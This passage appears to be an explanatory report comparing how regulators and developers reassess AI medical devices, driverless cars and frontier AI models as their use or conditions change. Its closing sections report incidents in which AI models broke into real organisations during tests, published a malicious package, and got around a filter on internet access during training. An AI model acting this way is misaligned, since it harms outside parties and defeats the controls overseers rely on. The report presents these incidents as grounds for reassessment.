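Makers of AI medical devices and driverless cars also update their software often, but some of those updates need a regulator's permission. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that helps diagnose or treat patients, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for cars that drive themselves. Both agencies have set out in writing which changes require another review, and most of these are changes the company itself makes.

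### Changing cleared medical software

Most AI devices enter the US market through a 510(k) clearance, for which the manufacturer shows that its device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. Under 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), the manufacturer needs a new clearance if a later change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or if it alters the intended use in a major way (Hendrix and Daley, 2017).

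The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) applies this rule to software. A change likely needs a new clearance if it could create or alter a hazardous situation, call for a new safeguard, or affect how the device works clinically. A security patch that affects nothing else usually doesn't need one, and neither does a change that only restores the last cleared version. The main tests were already in the 2016 draft, according to RAPS's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on 510(k) Device Modifications*.

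As with the nuclear change test, the company applies these criteria to its own product. The criteria suit software that changes every year or two, but they are awkward for machine learning. A developer with fresh patient data could retrain its algorithm every few months, and each retraining could affect clinical performance. Patients might then wait for a better version while the FDA reviewed it.

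### Approving changes in advance

Congress addressed this in December 2022 by authorising predetermined change control plans. The manufacturer submits the plan with its original application, and once the FDA has authorised it, the company can make the planned changes without applying again. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) notes that this may be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve. The current version of the guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan has three parts, which Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, summarises:

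- a description of the planned changes;
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them;
- an assessment of their impact.

The FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI software gives the example of hypothetical software that reads heart, blood pressure and oxygen signals from intensive care patients and sounds an alarm when it detects that someone is becoming unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms without missing more emergencies, and to perform consistently across groups of patients. The protocol sets out how the company will collect new data and establish which patients really were unstable, and what performance the new version must reach before release.

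The 2019 example predates the impact assessment, but an assessment of it would have to cover the risks of retraining. For instance, an algorithm retrained mostly on data from large hospitals might give fewer false alarms overall but miss more emergencies in small hospitals. The company would have to identify that risk and explain how its tests would catch it. The FDA also asks companies to assess the combined effect of all the planned changes, which helps to prevent a series of small changes from adding up to a large one that nobody reviewed.

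If the retrained version gives fewer false alarms, catches as many emergencies as before and passes every test in the protocol, the company can release it without a new application. But the company has to apply again if it finds that the software can also predict instability before it begins and wants to advertise this. Doctors would use a prediction differently from an alarm, and the plan didn't include prediction. The current guidance includes a flowchart and further scenarios for telling the two situations apart (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

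This arrangement is sensible, and the EU AI Act makes a similar allowance for changes that a provider has specified in advance. The FDA reviews the method once and doesn't have to repeat the review for every retraining. But the safety of later versions depends on how well the protocol's test data represent the patients who will use the device.

### The same software with different patients

A change control plan covers changes to the software, so a hospital can start using the same alarm on healthier patients, or halve the number of nurses who respond to it, without anyone having to consult the plan. The manufacturer would need FDA clearance to market the alarm for general wards, but a hospital can move it there on its own because the FDA regulates manufacturers, not doctors' decisions.

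In another invented example, the alarm goes off for 80 percent of patients who are becoming unstable and 10 percent of those who are not. The table assumes both rates stay the same on a general ward.

| Per 1,000 patients | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| Becoming unstable | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 80 | 16 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 47% | 14% |

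Both rates are the ones the FDA reviewed, but six out of seven alarms on the ward are now false. Monitoring more patients makes this worse. If the response team that used to cover 1,000 intensive care patients now covers 5,000 ward patients, it still gets 80 correct alarms, but 490 false ones instead of 90. Staff who answer that many false alarms may start to ignore them, which would make the device less effective than the study found even though its software is unchanged.

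A medical model can perform worse in hospitals than its developer's figures suggest, as happened with a widely used model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which makes electronic health records, supplied the model to hundreds of American hospitals without FDA review. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it 63 percent of the time, compared with 76 to 83 percent in Epic's own figures. Chance alone would give 50 percent.

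At a recommended alert level, the model flagged 18 percent of all hospital stays but missed 67 percent of the 2,552 in which the patient had sepsis. Only 12 percent of the flagged patients had sepsis. These results don't establish that the model had become outdated, because it may never have performed as well as Epic's figures suggested. Those figures came from other hospitals and used a different definition of sepsis.

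The pandemic is a cleaner example of changed conditions. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021), Wong, Cao and colleagues compared the model's alerts before and after the first wave arrived. The hospitals had 35 percent fewer patients but 43 percent more alerts, and the share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9 to 21 percent. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because severe COVID-19 can cause sepsis. Nurses had to respond whether or not they were correct, when hospitals were already under strain.

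*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) suggests that hospitals often can't check whether their patients resemble those in a device's original study. The paper reviewed the public summaries for 903 devices. Only about 56 percent reported a clinical performance study, and fewer than a third of those gave results by sex.

Lee and colleagues, in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), found that manufacturers had recalled 60 of 950 authorised devices at least once. About 43 percent of the 182 recalls came within a year of authorisation. A year leaves little time for patients or hospital practice to change, so many of these devices probably had faults that the original assessment missed. Recalls are a poor measure of slow decline in a device's accuracy, though, because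 nobody will notice the decline unless somebody is tracking it.

The FDA has begun to consider this kind of tracking. Its January 2025 draft guidance suggested that manufacturers describe how they would monitor a device's performance after release. In September 2025 it asked the public how to detect a decline in performance, what should prompt a closer look and who should be responsible. Neither document requires manufacturers or hospitals to do anything. Monitoring is also difficult when doctors and nurses act on a device's alarms. If a nurse prevents an emergency by treating a patient in time, a correct alarm can look false in the records.

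### California's driving permits

California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, a company applying for a deployment permit has to identify its vehicles' operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which they are designed to drive themselves. It must also list conditions in which they can't do so reliably, such as certain weather or types of road. The company's safety assessment covers the operational design domain, and the company has to certify that the vehicles can't drive themselves outside it. Hospital alarms have no comparable restriction, since they will work on any patient a nurse connects.

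Companies have to test cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before they can offer a driverless commercial service. For heavy trucks, each phase is 500,000 miles. They also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe.

A company that wants to change its operating conditions applies for an amendment. It needs an updated safety case and at least 25,000 more test miles for cars, or 250,000 for heavy trucks, across the proposed conditions. It also has to tell local authorities which roads it will use and when. The DMV can request more information and consult outside experts. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) lists seven kinds of change that require an amendment, from the level of automation to the days of operation. The law firm warns manufacturers to allow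 time for this when planning technical or operational changes.

A company that wants to drive on new types of road has to make its case first, but it doesn't seem to need to do so to add vehicles. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) mentions fleet size only as something the department can restrict, along with location, speed and weather, when public safety requires it. Companies must report their mileage, system failures, hard braking and immobilised vehicles, so the DMV should have the information to decide when a limit is necessary, but someone there has to notice a problem in the data and act on it.

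The mileage requirement for an amendment can reveal common faults but not rare ones. Over 25,000 miles, an ordinary human driver has only about a 0.03 percent chance of being in a fatal crash. The safety case therefore has to provide nearly all the evidence about the worst accidents.

### How many miles would be enough

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves by mileage alone. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. The calculation is the same as for a run of clean test queries, with miles in place of queries and the human death rate as the limit:

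n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

If cars drive that far without a death, we can be 95 percent confident that their death rate is no worse than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent, instead of only showing that it is below a limit, would take about 8.8 billion miles.

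In 2016 these figures made the task look hopeless, but fleets are much larger now. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about 2 million a week that October, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. At that rate, Waymo's total would be about 240 million by mid-November 2026. An average of 2.5 million a week, which is likely given how much the fleet grew, would have brought it to 275 million.

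Reaching that distance would not settle the matter, because the calculation assumes no deaths. One death raises the necessary distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to 578 million. The result also depends on which deaths are counted. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and someone in another car died. Few people would blame the Waymo, but the human death rate includes people killed by somebody else's driving.

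Injuries are more common than deaths, so they provide useful evidence sooner. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same cities, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death, and 92 percent fewer that injured a pedestrian. The researchers work for Waymo, but the study was peer-reviewed, and chance is unlikely to explain differences this large.

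The study covered surface streets in a few cities up to January 2025, so it can't show how the cars perform on freeways or with later software. A new release can introduce a fault that no earlier one had, as happened to Waymo a few weeks after it passed 100 million miles.

### Stopped school buses

NHTSA doesn't approve cars before they go on sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and the agency investigates possible defects afterwards and can order a recall. It also requires companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to NHTSA (2026), Waymo told the agency the same day and filed the required report five days later. The agency opened an investigation.

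American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. If a car drives past the bus without hitting anyone, crash reports would not reveal the fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's account of why its cars sometimes drove past stopped school buses.

Waymo had designed its software to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025 the company released a version that predicted other road users' behaviour in a new way, and by mid-September most of the fleet had it. After stopping for a school bus, a car running the new version could register itself as blocking the bus and move off while the stop arm was still out.

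Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such incidents and found the cause. The company decided on 30 October to release a fix outside its normal schedule, and installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. By then police had issued 12 citations linked to the fault, but there had been no collisions.

NHTSA learned of the problem from a media report that a Waymo had driven around a school bus in Atlanta while students were getting off, and it opened an investigation on 17 October. The agency had only one incident on file, but it reasonably inferred that there had very likely been others, because the fleet was driving 2 million miles a week. On 24 November, after the Austin school district had counted 19 violations, NHTSA emailed Waymo to ask whether it would stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times and whether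 it planned a recall. Waymo's safety board decided on 2 December to recall 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

Growth determined how quickly anyone found this fault but did not cause it, since the August release would have behaved the same way in a fleet of 50 cars. At 2 million miles a week, Waymo drove about 17 million miles between mid-September and the last citation on 14 November, or roughly 1.4 million miles per citation. At that rate, the 25,000 test miles that California requires for an amendment would have had less than a 2 percent chance of producing a citation. Police and cameras surely missed some cases, but even if there were ten times as many cases as citations, the chance of one occurring in the test miles would be only about 16 percent.

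### After the fix

Cars kept passing school buses after the update. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Austin had counted 23 violations by late January 2026, some of them after the recall, and that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. Atlanta's count starts three months before the August release, so that release may not explain every case. Both districts relied on their own records, Austin's from cameras mounted on the buses.

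The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case on 12 January 2026 that had a different cause. An empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus, which is some support for Waymo's claim that its cars handle school buses better than people do.

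In this case the software had stopped correctly and referred the decision to a person, who got it wrong. A software recall can't correct that kind of error. The company's safety record also depends on its operating practice, including how many assistants it employs, how it trains them and how many cars each one handles, and a growing fleet puts pressure on all three.

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the fix had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes only about five months of school, excluding the summer holidays.

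### Freeways, floods and a power cut

Waymo's later recalls show how a company can reduce a risk while it looks for a permanent fix. In April 2026 six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction, and Waymo again restricted freeway driving. It recalled 3,871 vehicles, began installing new software on 16 June and started to return to freeways on 25 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

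In another case, a single event led to a recall. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car drove at reduced speed into floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo restricted driving the same day wherever fast roads were likely to flood, and decided on a recall four days later.

These temporary limits fill a gap in the NRC's program, where a justification for ongoing operation covers only plants that are safe enough without remedial action. A taxi company can restrict its cars far more cheaply than a utility can shut down a reactor, because the company owns the whole fleet and can keep serving other roads. The company also decides when to lift the restriction. In Phoenix, the measures dealt with closed ramps, but a month later cars entered construction zones by another route.

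Scale itself was a problem during a major power failure in San Francisco in December 2025. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars froze without working traffic lights and blocked other traffic. Other drivers can get around one stopped car, but hundreds of cars running the same software can all stop at once, and fire engines may have to get past them. A crash rate per mile measured on ordinary days does not measure this risk.

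### Who notices and who decides

| | AI medical devices | California driving permits | Federal vehicle safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is likely to notice a problem | Manufacturer, for its own software; hospitals and researchers, for changes in patients or practice | Company, police, and the DMV through reported data | Company, school districts, press |
| Who decides what happens | Manufacturer judges whether to apply; FDA reviews the application | DMV | Company usually recalls voluntarily; NHTSA can order a recall |
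| Does growth alone prompt a review? | No | DMV can limit fleet size if safety requires it | No, though NHTSA considers mileage when it investigates |

Driverless cars are much easier to reassess in practice than medical devices, because one company owns the fleet and records what every vehicle does. Waymo could trace a pattern of incidents to a particular software release within weeks. A device manufacturer may never learn that a hospital has moved its alarm to another ward, and the hospital may not know which patients the FDA's review covered. A car's mistakes also happen in public, where a camera on a bus can record them. If a sepsis model misses a patient who then dies, the death can look like the ordinary result of a serious illness.

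### Letting approved products grow

There is a good case for letting an approved product expand without another review. Every copy of the software is the same, so in similar surroundings a regulator can scale up the first review's result to cover more copies, and a second review would mostly repeat the first.

Delay can also cause harm. Human drivers injure about 77 people per 100 million miles, according to Kalra and Paddock. If driverless cars injured half as many, a review that kept them from driving 100 million miles would lead to about 38 more injuries, assuming people drove those miles instead. Delaying a hospital alarm that catches emergencies nurses would have missed could cause harm in the same way.

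This argument is strongest when a company adds cars to streets it already serves, and weakest when growth changes the conditions in which the system operates. A new city may have different school buses, and a new hospital may have different patients. Remote assistants may have less attention to give each car as the fleet grows, and nurses may respond more slowly as alarms increase. A faulty software release can also reach thousands of cars within weeks, whereas a careless driver endangers the people on one route.

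Regulators could require a short check each time a fleet's size or a device's use doubles, since a full review at every stage of growth would be excessive. The company would count its incidents again, confirm that it still had enough staff to support the product, and work out what would happen if every copy failed at once. A fleet growing from 100 cars to 3,200 would need five checks. A medical device manufacturer would first have to find out how many patients its product monitors and in which wards, since current rules don't require hospitals to report this.

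## Reassessment rules for general-purpose AI models

A driverless car's permit covers certain roads and weather, and a medical device has an intended use. A general-purpose AI model has no such limits, because people buy it to do almost anything. Lawmakers have therefore had to choose other events that require a developer to reassess a model. The most common is the release of a new or altered model. European rules also require reassessment when the way people use a model changes or when a similar model is involved in an incident.

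### The EU's duties for the most capable models

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models have "systemic risk". The European Union's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* defines these risks as ones that come from the most advanced capabilities and significantly affect the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, rights or society. Under the Act's current text (European Commission, *Article 51*), regulators presume that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train it.

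According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. It can also demand information, gain access to a model and order a recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so a model released in July 2025 could be in use for two years before the duties apply to it.

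The Act does not set a schedule for repeating the assessment. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires developers to keep their technical documentation, including evaluation results, up to date, but an up-to-date document can still describe an old test. The detailed rules are in a code of practice that companies can follow to show that they comply. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI signed all of it, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that doesn't sign has to convince the Commission that it complies by other means.

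### When a developer must update its report

The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code requires each signatory to give the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, a Model Report by the time it releases a model. In the report, the developer explains why the risk is acceptable, lists the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and states its assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into products. The report is thus a written record of the study conditions, much like the safety analysis report behind a reactor's licence.

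The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The Code gives five examples:

- One of the conditions listed in the report has occurred.
- The model's capabilities, behaviour or access to tools have changed materially, or will.
- The way people use the model or build it into other systems has changed materially, or will.
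- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New evidence or better test methods suggest that the original assessment was materially inaccurate.

These grounds cover nearly every way an assessment can go out of date, including changes in how customers use a model. The fourth is unusually broad, because one developer's accident can oblige its competitors to reassess. The fifth also covers assessments that were wrong from the start. The drawback is that the Code doesn't define "materially", which the developer has to interpret first.

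Updating the report requires a full new risk assessment, although the developer can reuse parts that are still appropriate. If the developer deliberately changed the model, it must finish the assessment before releasing the new version. If something else prompted the update, such as an incident or a change in use, the developer only has to finish within "a reasonable amount of time". It must send the updated report to the AI Office within five business days of approving it internally.

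The Code also requires developers to update the report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if they will release a more capable model within a month, if the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed, or if the model's capabilities, tendencies and "affordances" (such as the tools and computing power available to it) have not changed since the last report.

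This last exception could remove the scheduled review when only the use of a model has changed. Suppose a company's model is unchanged, but customers have switched from asking it questions to letting it run their accounts overnight. The company might decide that the six-month update is unnecessary, and the change would then lead to an update only if someone noticed it and judged it material. The Code reduces this danger by requiring developers to monitor their models after release, for example by collecting user feedback and watching public forums for new patterns of use.

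Between full assessments, developers run quicker tests at trigger points they choose. The Code suggests defining these by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, computing power per task, or affordances. A company could therefore promise to retest its model each time the number of users doubles, but it isn't required to choose that trigger.

If the developer finds the risk unacceptable, or expects it to become so soon, it must restrict the model, withdraw it or add safeguards as necessary, and then assess the risk again. The developer must not proceed with an unacceptable risk. But the Code has no equivalent of the NRC's justification for ongoing operation, so the developer doesn't have to give a separate written explanation of why people can keep using the model until the new assessment is ready.

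### Changed products and changed purposes

The AI Act has a separate test for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or acts as a safety component in a regulated product. These systems need a new conformity assessment, which checks them against the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

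A new purpose can also create duties for a customer. Under Article 25, a company that gives a general-purpose AI system a high-risk purpose becomes the provider of a high-risk system. For example, an employer that sets up an ordinary chatbot to reject job applications may have to do the assessment that the chatbot's developer never did. This is a sensible way to deal with new practice, because the company that chose the new use knows about it first.

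None of this applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legislators cited late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. Systems already on the market by those dates will mostly fall under the rules only if their designs change significantly afterwards. A recruitment system sold in November 2027 could therefore spread from ten employers to ten thousand without an assessment under the Act if its design and purpose stayed the same. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not the designs change.

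The same regulation explicitly lets the AI Office reopen a decision. If the Office suspects that a company under its supervision is breaking the rules on AI systems, it can close the case in return for binding commitments, and it can reopen the case if any of the facts behind the decision change materially. The Office can therefore act on outdated study conditions without waiting for the company, but only after an investigation that ended in commitments.

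The European Commission would rarely treat a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model as the provider of a new model, because the modification must use more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. A company could fine-tune that model with a hundredth of the threshold amount, connect it to payment systems and sell it to millions of people without becoming the provider of a new model. The original developer would then have to find out about the new use and decide whether it was material.

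### State laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to its text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). A developer must publish a report before or when it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessment of catastrophic risks in the report.

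These large developers have to publish a safety framework and comply with it. They decide in that framework when a model counts as substantially modified, and review the framework at least once a year. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. A company's promise to retest a model is therefore legally binding in California until the company rewrites it, which gives cautious companies a reason to keep the promise vague.

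Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. This usefully adds to European practice, since several of the 2026 incidents happened inside companies before any release.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If a chatbot's advice contributed to one death in each of 60 unrelated conversations, those deaths would fall outside the definition because they came from separate incidents. The definition therefore leaves out the kind of harm that grows most directly with the number of users.

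California requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The EU Code's deadline for an initial report depends on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. On 20 July OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, so the Code would have required a report by 25 July, if the five-day limit applied to a research prototype. Whether the attack counted as a critical safety incident in California is debatable. It caused no known injuries, and an incident without injuries counts only if it involves harm on a catastrophic scale or deception of the developer that materially raises the risk of such harm.

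The California law doesn't require a company to get permission before deploying a model. ZwillGen notes that legislators left out several stricter parts of an earlier bill, SB 1047, including annual third-party audits and the ability to shut a model down completely.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers have had to register since November 2026, according to WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (October 2026) and Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). The act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

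President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). An auditor could catch an outdated assessment that the company had missed. But the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so nobody can use it to make a company repeat an assessment.

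### What the companies promised, and what they changed

The first company frameworks had numerical triggers for new tests, based on "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as well as raw computing power. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework* (2023) required them after every doubling. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) set a target of testing after every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

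The choice of multiple greatly affects the number of assessments. If a developer increases effective compute 64-fold, a rule based on doubling produces six assessments, a fourfold rule three and a sixfold rule two. But all three rules had the advantage that an outsider with the right data could check whether the company had followed them.

Later versions rely more on judgement. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened its reassessment interval from three months to six months of accumulated improvements. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic promised to publish every three to six months. It also dropped the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

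OpenAI's April 2025 version tied assessments to deployments instead of doublings of compute. It covers new frontier models and any significant change in an existing model's deployment conditions that makes the earlier reports "no longer reasonably applicable". In principle this is better than counting compute, because it depends directly on whether the study conditions still hold. OpenAI's examples are allowing customers to fine-tune the model, releasing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and adding significant new features. OpenAI makes all of these decisions, so the clause may miss what customers do on their own. In August 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the company planned to revise its rules again.

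In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. This is one of the few places where a framework mentions the scale of deployment.

### Does growth in use ever force a new assessment?

The table compares the main rules. It uses the earliest company frameworks for the compute triggers, and dated later versions for the rest.

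| Rule | Trigger | Who decides | Deadline | Can deployment continue meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, update for cause | Capability gain, new tools, new practice, incident or near miss, better evidence | Developer, under AI Office supervision | Before release if the developer changed the model; otherwise a reasonable time | Yes, unless the developer finds the risk unacceptable; an altered version has to wait |
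| EU Code, regular update | Calendar | Developer | Every six months, with exceptions | Yes |
| AI Act, systemic-risk class | Computing power, or a designation that can take account of user numbers | Commission | Developer notifies within two weeks of the compute threshold | A new model needs its assessment before release; designation alone doesn't remove a model from the market |
| AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Substantial modification, including a new purpose | Provider, sometimes with an outside body | Before the modified system enters use | Yes, for the unmodified system |
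| California SB 53 | New or substantially modified model | Developer | Before or at deployment | Yes, for existing versions |
| First company frameworks (2023–24) | Computing power; also calendar at Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Developer | At each compute step or every three months | Depended on the results and safeguards |
| OpenAI framework (April 2025) | New model, capability gain or new deployment conditions | OpenAI | Before the new deployment | Yes, for existing deployments |
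| Anthropic policy 3.0 (2026) | Calendar | Anthropic | Every three to six months | Yes |

Suppose a model's weekly users increase from 10 million to 1 billion while the model, its tools and the mix of requests stay the same. If it fails at the same rate, the expected number of failures rises a hundredfold. Nothing in SB 53 requires a new report, because the developer hasn't modified the model. The high-risk rules don't apply either, since neither the design nor the purpose has changed. A calendar rule may produce a review, but it would do so regardless of growth, and a product whose users increase by 10 percent a week grows about twelvefold in six months.

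The AI Act takes user numbers into account in one place, Annex XIII, which the Commission applies when it considers whether to designate a model below the compute threshold. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. It also considers the number of registered end-users, for which there is no set figure. A small model could therefore come under the rules because it is very popular, but only if the Commission decides to designate it.

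The test of 10,000 business users can put a model in the systemic-risk class only once. The largest models are already in that class because of their training compute, so reaching 10,000 business users, or even 10 million, changes nothing for them. The EU's chemicals law handles growth better because a company has to supply more information each time its tonnage reaches a higher band.

The Code comes closest to requiring a new assessment when use of these models grows. It lists the number of business users and end-users among the sources of systemic risk, and it makes a material change in use a ground for updating the report. A hundredfold increase should surely count as material, but the developer could argue that its original justification already allowed for growth, and the Code gives no figure that would settle the argument. Similarly, developers must consider parallel operation and interaction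 between AI systems when they identify risks, but no rule in the table requires a new assessment when a company goes from running ten agents together to running a thousand.

Growth in use alone never automatically triggers a new assessment of a model that the rules already cover. This matters most when growth attracts attackers, overwhelms the staff who review warnings, or brings agents into contact with one another, because assessors cannot then scale up the old risk estimate in proportion to use.

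### Anthropic's halted tests

The developers reopened assessments in the summer and autumn of 2026 after incidents, not because of growth. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The company had misconfigured the tests, and the incidents dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). A malicious software package that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 systems.

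Anthropic announced its response in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). It had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, making both decisions itself. These environments are computer settings in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success.

Stopping the tests was reasonable because they had become the source of the harm. But unlike shutting down a reactor, stopping tests means the developer learns less about models people are already using. Restarting only the tests with verified isolation would limit this drawback. Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (September 2026) that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident by 9 September, so the first three were not the full extent of the problem.

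### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved release

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its then-unreleased model GPT-6 Astra would reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused any internal work on the model that did not meet its strengthened controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026).

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It announced the pause on 18 August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, September 2026). On 1 September it rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, a level none of its earlier models had reached. Two days later it began a limited release in which only a small group of testers could use the full cyber capabilities.

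The reassessment therefore raised the risk rating but did not stop the release. That can be sound if the restrictions work, and a HIGH rank from the NRC likewise did not close a reactor. But OpenAI set the thresholds, assigned the rating, designed the restrictions and judged them sufficient while preparing to sell the product.

The second pause came within weeks. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around a filter on internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had also paused all other training, evaluation and operation of its most capable models that involved tools, broadly defined.

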